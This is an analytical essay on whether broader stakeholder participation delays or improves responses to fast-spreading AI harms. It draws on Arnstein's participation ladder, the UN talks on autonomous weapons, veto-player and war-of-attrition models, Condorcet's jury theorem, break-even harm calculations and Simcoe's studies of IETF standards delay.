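# Does wider stakeholder participation slow or improve responses to fast-moving AI harms?

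## Kinds of participation and the timescales of AI harm

Stakeholder participation means giving people outside a deciding body some part in its decisions. A stakeholder is any person or organisation that a decision affects or that must carry it out. For an AI system, stakeholders include its developer, the firms and public offices that run it, the people who use it, the people it harms, regulators, researchers and campaign groups. An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes or nearly causes harm. Some incidents take years to build up, as when a hiring tool quietly disadvantages one group of applicants. Others spread within hours or days, because one model can run in thousands of places at once and because AI agents (systems that act on computers by themselves) work faster than the people watching them.

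Consultation takes time, and in these fast incidents the harm grows while people talk. But outsiders may be the first to notice the harm, and they may know things about it that the company does not. Whether participation helps overall depends a good deal on what kind it is and which part of the response it enters.

### Width and depth

The width of participation is how many kinds of stakeholder a process includes, and its depth is how much power they have, from receiving information to holding a veto. *Gradual Voluntary Participation* (2026), a framework for newsrooms that use AI, similarly puts depth on one axis and scope, from a single newsroom's habits to public rule-making, on the other. It assigns specific decision rights to each level.

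International initiatives on technology usually invite international organisations, governments, companies and civil society. As Carnegie Council's *Five Challenges with Multistakeholder Initiatives on AI* (2021) points out, the seats often go to Western states, the largest technology firms and big charities with offices in capital cities, so participation is less broad than it appears. Many of these initiatives never settle whether they have the power to decide anything, and the most powerful participants then make the important decisions elsewhere.

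The usual scale for depth comes from Sherry Arnstein, who had advised the US housing department on citizen participation. Arnstein (1969), in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, arranged participation on eight rungs according to how far citizens could determine the result. On the bottom two, manipulation and therapy, officials only pretend to involve people. Then come informing, consultation and placation, which she called tokenism, and above them partnership, delegated power and citizen control. Most of her examples came from Model Cities, a federal programme for poor neighbourhoods:

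- **Informing.** In Providence, a city official answered a question about why the white half of a neighbourhood would get four of six playgrounds with a long technical talk on costs per square foot. The residents gave in.
- **Consultation.** Denver's planners assumed that residents who shopped at overpriced local stores needed consumer education. The residents explained that those stores gave credit and cashed their welfare cheques. The planners dropped the classes and agreed to create credit institutions instead.
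- **Partnership.** Philadelphia presented residents with a finished application of more than 400 pages. They threatened a protest, won a couple of weeks to review it, and rewrote the part on their own role. They ended up with five of eleven seats on the policy committee and a veto over plans going to the city council.
- **Delegated power.** In New Haven a neighbourhood corporation received $110,000 of the city's $117,000 planning grant, wrote the plan itself, and held eleven of the twenty-one seats on the board that reviewed it.

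In Denver, consultation caught a mistake that well-meaning experts had made, even though it sits low on Arnstein's ladder. The residents didn't need formal power, only somebody to listen, which Arnstein complained that consultation does not guarantee. Partnership and delegated power also let participants stop a decision, and therefore delay it. But the ladder ranks participation by power, not by speed or the quality of results, and Arnstein listed higher cost and lower efficiency among the objections to community control that people should take seriously.

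Most participation in AI gives stakeholders little power. An essay on the OECD's AI policy site, *To be truly participative, stakeholder involvement should follow an AI system's entire lifecycle*, cites a review of 80 participatory AI initiatives, the vast majority of which only consulted particular communities on narrow details of implementation. The essay argues that policymakers should stop using "engagement" for both gathering opinions and sharing binding authority. The distinction also matters for speed, since if we knew that a comment period took six weeks, we would still know little about how long a veto would delay a response.

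### Consensus, majority and penholder

Depth also depends on the rule a group uses to make decisions. Under a consensus rule, a decision passes only if there is no sustained opposition from any important part of the interests concerned. Standards bodies define consensus in nearly these terms, and WMIA's *US/TAG Glossary*, written for American delegates to international standards committees, also requires an effort to reconcile everyone's views. Under this definition, one delegate's persistent objection does not necessarily block a decision.

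Diplomats often apply consensus more strictly. Any of the 128 member countries of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons can block a decision, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The members met in Geneva in November 2026 to discuss autonomous weapons. Halfway through the week, 98 states backed a legally binding instrument, by the count in Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) reports that at about two o'clock on the last morning, the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument with prohibitions and restrictions. Russia objected, and by half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions had gone. Løvold writes for an advocacy group that wants a treaty, but the ABC report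 confirms the weakened outcome. The conference finished roughly on time, so the veto caused very little delay that week, but it led to a weaker text and two more years of talks.

A majority rule removes that veto. On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) resolution passed by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions. At the same session a resolution on military AI passed by 167 to 5, with Russia and the United States among the five, according to the UN record. Neither resolution binds the states that voted against it, which is the weakness of majority voting when those states build the weapons.

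In a penholder procedure, one group writes the text, hears comments, and decides which to accept. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) describes a large-scale example. Twenty-nine nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a member of an advisory panel, while more than 100 independent experts, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, had full discretion over the content. So a process can consult widely while leaving decisions to a narrower group. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) instead works by consensus. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Murray, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants at an expert workshop liked the IPCC as a model but thought its consensus structure had exposed it to pressure from governments that preferred conservative estimates.

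### Detection, containment, remedy and rule-making

Security teams divide their work on an incident into phases. CoSAI's *AI Incident Response* (2026), from an industry coalition on AI security, goes from preparation to detection and analysis, then containment, eradication and recovery, then a review. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) similarly lists preparing, detecting, containing, remediating and learning. Both describe how an organisation handles its own incident. A public response must also settle whether the rules should change for everyone. Adding that stage and leaving out preparation gives four stages. The timescales below are rough ranges.

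| Stage | What happens | Usual timescale | What "slow" means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Someone notices a harm and others establish that it is real | Minutes to days; months for harms spread thinly over many people | Nobody able to stop the harm knows about it |
| Containment | A company or authority pauses the system, cuts its access or withdraws a feature | Minutes to days | People know, and the harm still spreads |
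| Remedy | Repair, investigation, compensation, court action | Weeks to years | Victims wait and evidence goes stale |
| Rule-making | Regulators, legislators or standards bodies change what everyone must do | Months to years | The next system arrives under the old rules |

The fastest response times come from AI companies' monitoring of AI agents. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) infers from public information that automated monitors check an agent's full record within about 30 minutes of its finishing, and that staff who receive an alert are expected to dismiss it as a false alarm or pause the agent within another 30 minutes. Staff can take longer when many alerts overwhelm a small review team. In conventional computer security, by contrast, identifying and containing a breach often takes days to months, according to *AIR* (2026), which tests an incident-response system built into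 AI agents.

Detection is also difficult because signs of trouble are scattered among developers, cloud providers, the businesses that build on a model and the people who use their products. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that no single actor can see them all. Public incident databases help, but they draw heavily on news stories. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) argues that emergency responders may need information within hours or minutes, whereas the EU's legal reporting deadlines alone run from 2 to 15 days.

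Remedy takes several forms, some much slower than others. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), a taxonomy of responses to real incidents, includes technical recovery, investigation, compensation, and intervention by courts and police among its categories. A firm can restore a service in an afternoon and still be in litigation over the incident years later. Rule-making is the slowest stage. One campaigner at the Geneva meeting said the discussion it was part of was in its fourteenth year.

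These stages overlap in practice. *The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident*, an early proposal for dividing up responsibility, treats its periods as shifts of emphasis and recommends that responders preserve evidence for the later investigation before anybody settles on an explanation. Still, a delay that is trivial in one stage can be ruinous in another. Philadelphia residents asked for a couple of weeks to read 400 pages, which is a modest request for neighbourhood planning but far too long when staff should pause a misbehaving agent within half an hour.

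Adding people has different effects at different stages of a response. Someone who reports a harm needs nobody's agreement, so extra reporters add no waiting time, although they may add false alarms that somebody has to sort through. If a company needs someone's approval before it pauses a system, the pause has to wait for that person. More people can still speed up containment if they share the work of reviewing alerts and do not each have to sign off.

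### Three sources of legitimacy

A body that acts quickly may still lack legitimacy, which is people's acceptance that it is entitled to decide, whether or not they like the decision. Political scientists studying the European Union have traced legitimacy to three sources. In 1999, Fritz Scharpf distinguished input legitimacy, which comes from citizens' participation in making laws, from output legitimacy, which comes from how well the laws solve problems. Schmidt (2010), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, added throughput legitimacy, which comes from a process that is efficient, transparent, accountable and open to outside groups.

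Scharpf's output legitimacy, which rests on results, is the natural defence of small, fast bodies. Moravcsik and Sangiovanni, in *On Democracy and "Public Interest" in the EU*, relate his observation that every advanced democracy hands some decisions to central banks, constitutional courts, prosecutors and technical agencies, and has good reasons for doing so. But in the first hours of an incident there are no results yet. Throughput legitimacy, which rests on the quality of the process, is easier to provide quickly. A regulator that orders a shutdown overnight can publish its reasons in the morning, name the official responsible and hear an appeal within the week. However, Schmidt (2019), in *Is there a deficit of throughput legitimacy in the EU?*, holds that a good process is indispensable but cannot replace participation or good results.

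### Delay and deadlock, or better decisions

Some argue that including more voices causes delay and deadlock. Diplomats who have worked under the consensus rule have said so, including Frederico Meyer, Brazil's ambassador at the Geneva talks, who told reporters that technology was moving faster than diplomacy and that diplomats were "very slow". Defence planners also worry about delay. In January 2026 the Pentagon required its forces to deploy the latest AI models within 30 days of public release, which is faster than ordinary procurement and review would allow. Participants in a workshop held by Jackson and colleagues expected wide participation to make agreement harder and to give parties openings for strategic pressure, but they also expected a small specialist body to struggle to gain trust and access to information.

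The opposing claim is that wider participation brings earlier warning, fewer mistakes and readier compliance. Much of the official guidance on responsible AI tends to favour participation, but often for reasons that have little to do with emergencies. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (2025), a review of that guidance, counts 26 organisations that want participation in order to rebalance decision power. That is an argument about fairness, and it would hold even if participation slowed every response.

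The arguments that participation improves results are more specific. On earlier warning, *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026) found that outsiders such as journalists, users and regulators had identified 456 of 480 incidents, while the companies' own monitoring had identified only 24. These figures probably overstate the outsiders' share, since an incident that a firm catches and fixes quietly may never reach a researcher's list. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people reported 38.3% of incidents and automated monitors caught the rest. Cases like Denver's support the argument that participation reduces mistakes. On compliance, the OECD-hosted essay warns that people may reject systems they are meant to use if those systems are introduced without shared governance.

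Some advocates go much further than consultation. *The Last Vote* (2025) proposes public comment for low-risk uses of language models, citizen panels for medium-risk uses, and binding shared governance with vetoes for high-risk ones. This appears to put the most vetoes where a mistake would do the most damage and a fast harm would leave the least time to respond. High risk and urgency often occur together, but they call for different procedures. The proposal makes more sense for deciding whether a hospital may adopt a system than for deciding whether to switch it off immediately.

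Enow, a public policy student at Oxford, argues in the short essay *The 30-Day problem* that democracies can act quickly without dropping their checks. She is responding to what strategists call the "democracy speed gap", the supposed advantage of governments that need not consult anyone. She suggests that elected representatives set broad limits in advance, standing expert bodies make rapid technical decisions within those limits, and auditors review the decisions afterwards. She adds that speed without scrutiny also does harm, citing Chinese COVID-tracking apps whose false positives confined people to lockdown.

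The idea is attractive because it moves the slow, participatory work so that it happens before an emergency. But Enow's examples mostly concern adopting AI quickly, which is a different task from stopping a harm quickly. And limits agreed in advance fit only harms that somebody foresaw, so the expert body's authority will be least secure in a new kind of incident, when people will most want to know where that authority came from. The OECD-hosted essay favors community control but concedes that emergencies need quick decisions and that community governance takes time. It recommends separating the decisions that need rapid central action from those that only look urgent to the engineers.

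### Measurements that would separate the claims

A single figure for "response time" cannot settle whether participation slows responses, because participation may shorten one stage and lengthen another. In a hypothetical case, outside reporters bring a harm to light three days sooner, but consulting them adds six hours before containment. The response would be six hours slower if measured from the first official report, but nearly three days faster if measured from when the harm began.

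So researchers have to measure time from the onset of harm, as nearly as anyone can date it, and record separately when somebody first noticed the harm, when it stopped spreading, when victims got a remedy and when a rule changed. They would also need to note who raised the alarm, how many kinds of stakeholder took part, what power each had and what decision rule applied. Useful measures of quality are how often a body reversed its decision, how often it paused a harmless system and how often the same harm came back. Useful measures of compliance are the share of firms that did what the decision required and how soon they did it.

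If the delay claim is right, containment should take longer as more parties hold a veto, even among incidents of similar difficulty, and the extra time should not reduce reversals or repeat harms. If the opposite claim is right, wider participation should bring harms to light sooner and lead to fewer reversals and less resistance, by enough to outweigh the added hours. The comparison has to be among incidents of similar difficulty because contentious problems attract more participants and also take longer to resolve. The number of parties and the length of a process could therefore be correlated even if no participant had delayed anything.

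## Theory: why more participants can delay a decision or improve it

The simplest reason extra parties might slow a response is that unanimous agreement becomes less likely as a group grows. Suppose that each party independently accepts a proposal with probability 0.9 and that all of them must agree. With n parties, the first proposal passes with probability 0.9 to the power n, which is 59% with 5 parties, 35% with 10 and 12% with 20. If the group makes a new proposal after each failure, 5 parties need 1.7 attempts on average and 20 need 8.2. At a week per attempt, that is about 12 days for 5 parties and 58 days for 20.

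The decision rule matters at least as much as the number of parties. If the group of twenty can act despite up to two objections, the first proposal passes 68% of the time. If it needs only fourteen votes, roughly a two-thirds majority, the proposal almost always passes.

American criminal juries, most of which must be unanimous, provide some evidence on whether real groups follow this arithmetic. After a Supreme Court ruling in 1970, many states cut some of their juries from twelve people to as few as six, partly to get fewer hung juries. *Jury Size and the Hung-Jury Paradox* (Luppi and Parisi, 2013) reports that probability theory implied a fall in the rate of hung juries from 5.5% to 2.1%, but the rate in state courts was 6.2% in 1980–98. This comparison is weak evidence, because many felony trials kept twelve jurors and other things changed over those decades. However, most of the direct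 comparisons the paper reviews also found no significant difference between juries of six and twelve. The paper's explanation is that jurors speak in turn and influence one another, so a large group can converge about as easily as a small one.

Juries also agree far more often than they would if jurors decided independently. Twelve independent people who each accept with probability 0.9 would be unanimous 28% of the time, but real juries of twelve were unanimous about 94% of the time. However, jurors have no stake in the verdict and keep talking until they agree or give up. A company whose product is in question has more reason to hold its position, so the independent calculation fits interested parties better than it fits jurors.

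### Veto players

Those parties' preferences matter as well as their number. Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, defined a veto player as an individual or group that must agree before the status quo can change. He counted one veto player in a single-party government of the British kind and several in coalitions and in presidential or federal systems. In his theory, change becomes harder as veto players become more numerous and their positions move further apart. It also becomes harder when each one is more united internally, because a divided party contains more possible majorities for a proposer to win over.

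A small example shows how the number of veto players and the distance between their preferences interact. Suppose officials can restrict a chatbot on a scale from 0 (no limits, the status quo) to 10 (complete shutdown), and each veto player accepts any restriction closer to its ideal than 0 is. A regulator whose ideal is 8 would accept any restriction. A hospital that uses the chatbot and prefers 3 would accept anything up to 6, so the two can agree on anything in that range. Adding an insurer whose ideal is 5 changes nothing, because it would accept all of those options. Adding a developer whose ideal is 1 lowers the limit to 2, and a party that prefers the status quo would block any restriction. In this example, an extra veto matters only if its holder is more reluctant to restrict the chatbot than every existing veto player.

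According to *Veto Players and Policy Trade Offs*, the predominant view in political science is that governments with more veto players can commit to a policy more firmly but adapt less well to shocks. Firm commitment is an advantage for rules that companies will spend years building around. But containment is a response to a shock, so adapting poorly is the bigger problem there.

A veto protects the status quo, so who benefits from it depends on the default. A veto prolongs the harm if a system keeps running until everyone agrees to stop it, but prolongs the pause if the system stays off until everyone agrees to restart it.

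A group could also let any single member order a pause. Suppose each member independently has a 30% chance of recognising a real harm on the first day. With 5 members, the chance that at least one does is 83%, and with 20 it is 99.9%. But if each member also has a 5% chance of wrongly pausing a harmless system, the chance of a wrongful pause rises from 23% with 5 members to 64% with 20. Here more participants make the response faster but less accurate, the reverse of what people usually expect.

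### Wars of attrition in committees

Parties with vetoes often have a favourite proposal and may prefer to wait in the hope that their rivals give in. Game theorists call this a war of attrition. Levin's (2004) lecture notes, *Wars of Attrition*, set out a simple version in which two parties compete for a prize, both lose something each day, and the contest ends when one gives up. A party will wait another day only if its chance of winning that day, multiplied by the value of the prize, is at least as large as its loss from waiting. If the prize is worth 10 to each side and each loses 1 a day, the contest is in balance when each side has about a one in ten chance of giving up on any day. It then lasts five days on average, and the two sides' combined losses from waiting average 10, the whole value of the prize.

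The model also has a solution in which one side gives up at once and nobody wastes anything. It does not predict which of the two solutions will occur, although a known front-runner makes the quick one more likely.

More rivals can make the contest longer. Suppose the prize is worth between 0 and 12 to each party, and only that party knows how much. Each month of waiting costs a party 1, and a party that has given up still bears half that cost until the contest ends. Levin's method gives an average length of 2 months with two rivals and 3.5 months with three.

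Biologists first used such models to study conflict between animals, and economists later applied them to standards committees, where engineers, mostly from companies, agree on technical specifications so that different firms' products work together. In *Coordination through Committees and Markets*, Farrell and Saloner (1988) compared a committee, which negotiates before anyone commits, with a market, where one firm moves first and hopes that the others follow. In their model, the committee is slower but more likely to get everyone onto the same standard, and it does better overall even after counting the value of speed. A hybrid, in which firms keep talking but any of them may go ahead alone, does better still. In an AI incident, the hybrid would let a company switch off its own system while the industry is still discussing a common response.

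Farrell and Simcoe (2009), in *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization*, point out that when the two sides in the 1988 model are evenly matched, immediately choosing a proposal at random beats the committee. But that model leaves out differences in quality. In Farrell and Simcoe's own model, two sponsors each know the quality of their own proposal but not the other's, and they cannot compromise or pay each other. Sponsors of better proposals hold out longer, so the better proposal wins, but only after a delay. The delay depends on vested interest, which is how much more a sponsor gains when its own proposal wins than when the rival's does. If a sponsor gains the same either way, there is no delay.

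The table applies their formulas to proposals whose quality is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Each figure is the average quality of the winning proposal, reduced for the time lost in choosing it. The best possible figure is 0.67.

| Winner's gain compared with loser's | Hold out until one side concedes | Toss a coin at once | Hold out until a deadline, then toss a coin |
|---|---|---|---|
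| Equal | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Twice as large | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Three times as large | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.55 |

So moderate vested interest is enough to make holding out worse than a coin toss, and a deadline helps in both of the cases where the parties have a stake in which proposal wins. The best deadline in those cases falls when waiting has used up roughly a tenth of the value. Farrell and Simcoe accept that an organisation would struggle to defend a coin toss, and that announcing one might attract weak proposals. They suggest giving a tie-breaking vote to a neutral participant, who doesn't need to know which proposal is better. Adding this participant speeds up the decision because someone with no stake can end the deadlock.

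Some of the model's assumptions favor committees. It assumes that sponsors hold out longer only when their proposals are better, but large firms often need an agreement less urgently than small ones and can outlast them with a worse proposal. The model also counts only committee members' payoffs. If each day of waiting hurts members twice as much, they concede twice as fast and the total loss stays the same. In many AI incidents, however, the harm falls on people outside the committee, so members feel little pressure to concede. In Levin's example, cutting the daily loss from 1 to 0.1 lengthens the average contest from five days to fifty. This is a reason to include the people being harmed, although giving them a veto might add another party that can hold out.

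Not all committees work this way. *Governing the Anti-commons* (Simcoe, 2013) uses a bargaining model of standards bodies, but notes that economists have also modelled them as certifiers of quality and as joint research ventures.

### Majorities and shared errors

The mathematical case that participation improves decisions goes back to the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published in 1785. Suppose a group chooses between two options by majority vote, one option is correct, and each voter independently picks it with the same probability, above one half. Then a larger group (of odd size, to avoid ties) is more likely to be right, and its accuracy approaches 100% as it grows.

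With three voters who are each independently right 60% of the time, all three are right in 21.6% of cases and exactly two are right in 43.2%, so the majority is right in 64.8%. With five voters the figure is 68%, and with 25 it is 85%. If each voter is right only 40% of the time, adding voters makes the majority less accurate, and a majority of 25 voters is right only 15% of the time.

A majority vote doesn't require everyone to agree, and a chair can ask 25 people for their judgment at the same time. So in principle, more participants can improve a decision without the delay that vetoes cause.

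The weak point in Condorcet's argument is the assumption that voters are independent. People can vote in secret without ever having spoken to one another and still make the same mistake, because something else has influenced them all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) lists shared evidence, shared concepts and methods, and shared conditions such as noise or heat. It also describes a tension with Condorcet's other assumption, that each voter is more likely to be right than wrong. Voters look independent only once we hold fixed their shared influences, including the evidence they saw. But in some of those fixed situations the evidence is misleading, and then most voters are probably wrong.

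Dietrich and List (2004) adapt the theorem in *A Model of Jury Decisions Where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence*. Each juror in their model has a better than even chance of reading the evidence as an ideal observer would, but the evidence itself may be misleading, as when the wind has blown an innocent person's hair to the crime scene. Adding jurors removes mistakes in reading the evidence but can't correct the evidence, so a majority's accuracy approaches the probability that the evidence is sound and goes no higher.

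Suppose there is an 80% chance that the evidence is sound, and each juror reads it correctly 60% of the time. The majority is right either because the evidence is sound and most jurors read it correctly, or because it is misleading and most of them misread it. With 5 jurors, the probability that the majority is right is 0.8 × 0.68 + 0.2 × 0.32, or 61%.

| Number of voters | Each has separate evidence | All share the same evidence |
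|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 56% |
| 5 | 68% | 61% |
| 25 | 85% | 71% |
| No limit | 100% | 80% |

In the early hours of an AI incident, most people are probably working from the same company statement or a few screenshots. Twenty more experts reading that material would add much less than a few people with different information, such as a hospital's own records or a user's account of what the system did. On this view, the range of participants matters more than their number. Denver's residents improved the city's plan because they knew why they shopped where they did, and additional planners would probably have repeated the original mistake.

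The theorem also requires a question with a correct answer, such as whether a model is leaking passwords. How to divide the cost of a shutdown between a developer and its customers is a distributional conflict, a disagreement that arises because different options benefit different parties. A vote may be a fair way to settle it, but it has no correct answer for the majority to find. Many incidents involve both kinds of question, and a group might do well to vote on the facts before bargaining over the costs.

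### Dahl's dilemma

In *A Democratic Dilemma* (Political Science Quarterly, 1994), the American political theorist Robert Dahl described a conflict between "system effectiveness" and "citizen participation". A large political unit can deal with problems that a small one cannot, but each citizen has less influence in it. Dahl said in a 1999 lecture in Siena that from about 500 BCE until the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, people generally thought popular government suited only very small units such as city-states. Rome kept the institutions of a city-state long after it had outgrown them, and they did not suit extensive participation by citizens across the republic.

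Dahl's argument is about scale and involves speed only indirectly. A city council can hear from every resident harmed by a faulty system, but it can't switch off a model that runs in forty countries. An international body might be able to coordinate the shutdown, but a resident of that city would have almost no influence over that body. If the harm spreads quickly, there is no time to build an institution that can stop it and also hear from the people affected.

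Dayican, Denters and van der Kolk describe a remedy Dahl proposed after the opposition to the EU's Maastricht Treaty in 1992. He wanted citizens to have real control over smaller-scale decisions that matter in their daily lives, so that larger institutions would not leave them feeling powerless. In an AI incident, this might mean that a national or international authority orders a pause, and each school or hospital decides with the people who use it whether to restart the system. This works only if a local restart cannot spread the harm elsewhere.

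### A break-even calculation

A simple illustrative model can weigh delay against improvement. Suppose that harm accumulates at h units a day until somebody acts. A measure adopted at once has probability p of being a bad one, and a bad measure causes L units of harm. Consulting first takes d days and lowers that probability to q. Consulting therefore prevents (p − q)L units of expected harm from bad measures, but hd units accumulate in the meantime. Consulting first reduces total expected harm when (p − q)L is greater than hd.

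Let p be 0.4, q be 0.1, L be 200 and d be 30 days. The benefit of consulting is 0.3 × 200, or 60. If harm runs at 1 a day, the wait adds 30 in harm, so consulting is worthwhile. At 10 a day, the wait adds 300, and consulting is a bad mistake. Consulting breaks even if harm runs at 2 a day for the full 30 days, or at 10 a day for six days.

The decision rule affects the delay, d. With the weekly attempts described earlier and 2 units of harm a day, waiting for five veto holders adds about 24 units of harm, so consulting them is still worthwhile, but waiting for twenty adds about 115, which outweighs the benefit.

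A provisional measure changes the result. This is a rule or order that takes effect at once, then lapses or gives way to a permanent rule after consultation. Some internet governance bodies can adopt such measures. If one stops 90% of the harm, a 30-day wait that would otherwise cause 10 units of harm a day causes 30 units in total instead of 300, and consultation is once again the better choice. The table shows the harm during the wait plus the expected harm from a bad final measure.

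| Option | Total cost at 1 a day | Total cost at 10 a day |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once and don't consult | 80 | 80 |
| Consult for 30 days, then act | 50 | 320 |
| Provisional measure now, consult for 30 days, then act | 23 | 50 |

### When provisional measures go wrong

The calculation so far leaves out errors caused by the provisional measure itself. This is unrealistic because officials adopt that measure in the same hurry and with the same information as an immediate permanent one. In the fast case, the provisional measure beats acting at once by 80 to 50, but several kinds of error can eliminate that margin of 30.

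A measure may do damage while it is in force, for example by shutting off a harmless service. If there is a 40% chance of such a mistake, the expected damage over 30 days is 12 times the daily damage from the mistake. The margin is gone once that daily damage reaches 2.5. Pausing a chatbot that writes advertisements would probably stay below that limit, but pausing one that helps dispatch ambulances might not. A narrower measure, or an appeal that people can win within days, would reduce the damage.

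The measure may also fail to stop the harm. To beat immediate permanent action in the fast case, it has to prevent at least 80% of the harm on average. A measure that normally prevents 90% meets that threshold only if it fails completely no more than about one time in nine.

A temporary order also carries a political risk, because firms adapt to it, officials defend it, and people who would have argued against it may decide the matter is settled. If the consultation then lowers the chance of a bad final measure only to 0.25, instead of 0.1, its benefit falls from 60 to 30, which only equals the harm that continues while it runs. An expiry date would help, provided the authority cannot simply keep renewing the order.

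The calculation also assumes that harm arrives at a steady rate, but a harm that spreads by copying itself may grow much faster. If it starts at 1 on the first day and doubles every day, the total passes 60 on the sixth day, so a consultation has to finish within five days instead of sixty. A provisional measure that blocks 90% of cases but does not slow the doubling extends that limit only to nine days. Responders to this kind of harm need a measure that stops the growth, even if it does little about existing cases.

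## Statistical studies of how long decisions take

Some bodies publish the date of every draft, which lets researchers check models of delay against real decisions. One of the best records belongs to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an open organisation that writes technical standards for the internet, including those behind email and web traffic. *Delay and de jure standardization* (Simcoe, 2006) reports that 21 people attended the first IETF meeting in 1986 and that by 2001 meetings regularly drew more than 2,000. The chapter, an early study of how the size, scope and membership of IETF committees relate to the time they need, documents a marked slowdown as the internet became commercial. Companies arrived in the same years that attendance grew, so the slowdown could have come from the number of people, the money at stake or harder technical problems.

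### When a committee waits too long

Simcoe (2010), in *Standard Setting Committees*, built a model to separate useful delay from wasteful delay. Each committee member sponsors one design. In every round, members pay a cost to take part and may improve their designs. The sponsor of the best design then offers it to the others, perhaps with a concession such as a cheap patent licence, and the committee adopts it only if everyone accepts. The model differs in this way from a war of attrition, in which rivals can only wait or give in.

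Some waiting is worthwhile, because a better design may turn up later. The members wait too long only if the winner gains something that the others don't, such as licence fees or a head start in the market, and concessions take more from the firm that makes them than they give the firm that receives them. If firms could pay one another in cash, the winner would buy its rivals' agreement at the right moment. Standards bodies tend to restrict such payments, often because they fear antitrust lawsuits.

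Suppose the best design available to a committee each month is equally likely to score anywhere from 0 to 100, and each month of delay takes 2 points off the result for every member. If no member cares whose design wins, the committee should accept the first one that scores at least 80, because at 80 another month of waiting would raise the score by an average of 2 points, which only makes up for the delay. A design that good appears in one month out of five, so the average wait is five months.

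Now suppose there are two members, the winner gains an extra 30, and concessions are impossible. Each member has an even chance of winning that prize later, so each turns down designs that it would otherwise accept. The committee's threshold rises to 90, and its average wait rises from five months to ten. The winning design scores 95 on average instead of 90, but each member loses 10 from the longer wait.

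| Committee | Lowest score accepted | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody gains extra from winning | 80 | 5 months |
| Two members, winner gains an extra 30 | 90 | 10 months |
| Four members, winner gains an extra 30 | 86 | 7.2 months |
| Ten members, winner gains an extra 30 | 83 | 5.8 months |

In this example, adding members shortens the delay because someone with a one in ten chance of winning has less reason to hold out than someone with an even chance. The example unrealistically assumes that the supply of designs is the same for every size of committee. In Simcoe's more general result, committee size has an ambiguous effect on delay, although the delay approaches the efficient level as the committee becomes very large.

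This result differs from the earlier arithmetic, in which twenty veto holders took almost five times as long as five, because the assumptions differ. In the arithmetic, each party had its own independent reason to object, whereas in Simcoe's model everyone agrees about quality and holds out only for the prize. An extra party might therefore slow a group a great deal if it brings a new objection, but hardly at all if it only competes for the same prize.

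### Documents that need no endorsement

A committee with more at stake may also have harder work to do, so Simcoe needed a comparison group. The IETF provides one because it publishes two kinds of documents. Standards specify exactly how developers should do something and carry the IETF's endorsement, while informational and experimental documents do not carry its endorsement. Both kinds go through the same process, often in the same committee, and slow chairs, crowded review queues and difficult technology delay both. Only the standards create commercial winners and losers. For example, Microsoft and AOL submitted rival instant messaging proposals to one committee while they were fighting over that market.

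Simcoe measured the stakes by the share of email domains on each committee's mailing list that belonged to the private sector in the year before a draft appeared, which he called the "suit-to-beard" ratio. Across the IETF, the private sector's share of participants rose from roughly 50% in 1993 to more than 80% in 2001. Committees with more company engineers might have produced standards slowly because their technology was difficult, but that should have slowed their other documents too, so Simcoe counted only the additional delay for standards.

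His data cover 2,601 drafts from 249 committees, submitted between 1993 and 2003. Standards took 774 days on average from first draft to last revision, and documents without endorsement took 595. In his main estimate, from 1,166 published documents, each percentage point of private-sector participation added 7.8 days to a standard. A rise of 30 points, about what the IETF went through, would add 234 days, or nearly eight months. Other methods give different figures:

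| Method | Extra days per percentage point | Extra days for a 30-point rise |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 7.8 | 234 |
| Only documents with similar characteristics | 6.8 | 204 |
| Comparison within the same committee | 5.4 | 162 |
| Correction for drafts that change category | 12.3 | 369 |
| Standards alone, with no comparison group | 4.2 | 126 |

The correction for changes of category accounts for authors who give up on endorsement when they meet fierce resistance. One proposal went through 48 revisions as a would-be standard before the IETF published it as information only. Cases like this make the comparison group look slower than it should, which hides some of the effect of conflict. Simcoe estimated the category that authors had originally intended by counting words such as "must" and "shall" in the first draft. The resulting estimate, 12.3 days, is the least precise in the table,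 but it suggests that the main estimate is not too high.

Even so, conflict over stakes explains only part of the slowdown. Average times rose by 49 days a year for standards and by 31 days a year for documents that nobody had much reason to fight over. Causes that affected only standards therefore account for 18 days a year, a little over a third of the increase for standards.

These results concern the mix of interests in a committee and provide little evidence about the effect of its size. A committee of 30 people, nearly all from companies, would score higher on Simcoe's measure than a committee of 300 with many academics. His main estimates control for how many drafts a committee was handling and how much email it had produced, but not for the number of people.

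The results for academic and non-profit authors are less favourable to wide participation. When a draft had such an author, the gap between standards and other documents was about five months wider. In the comparison within committees, the difference fell to three months and was no longer statistically significant. Simcoe's explanation is that these authors usually work on only one or two standards, so they can't trade a concession in one committee for a favour in another. They may also have held out because they had good objections.

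Some of the delay may have been useful. Later documents cited the slower standards more often than the quicker ones, and Simcoe found no such pattern among documents without endorsement. Longer argument may have produced better standards, but Simcoe acknowledges that important standards may attract both more argument and more citations.

### Slower standards from a smaller community

Internet standards have become even slower since Simcoe's data ended. The time from first draft to publication rose from 469 days in 2001 to 1,170 days in 2020, and the number of revisions more than doubled, according to *Speed of the standards process*, a message Perkins sent to an IETF mailing list in 2023. Perkins took the figures from *Characterising the IETF Through the Lens of RFC Deployment* (2021), in which McQuistin, Karan and colleagues analysed 8,711 published documents and 2.4 million emails. The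 figures measure time to publication and cover more than new standards, so they aren't directly comparable with Simcoe's.

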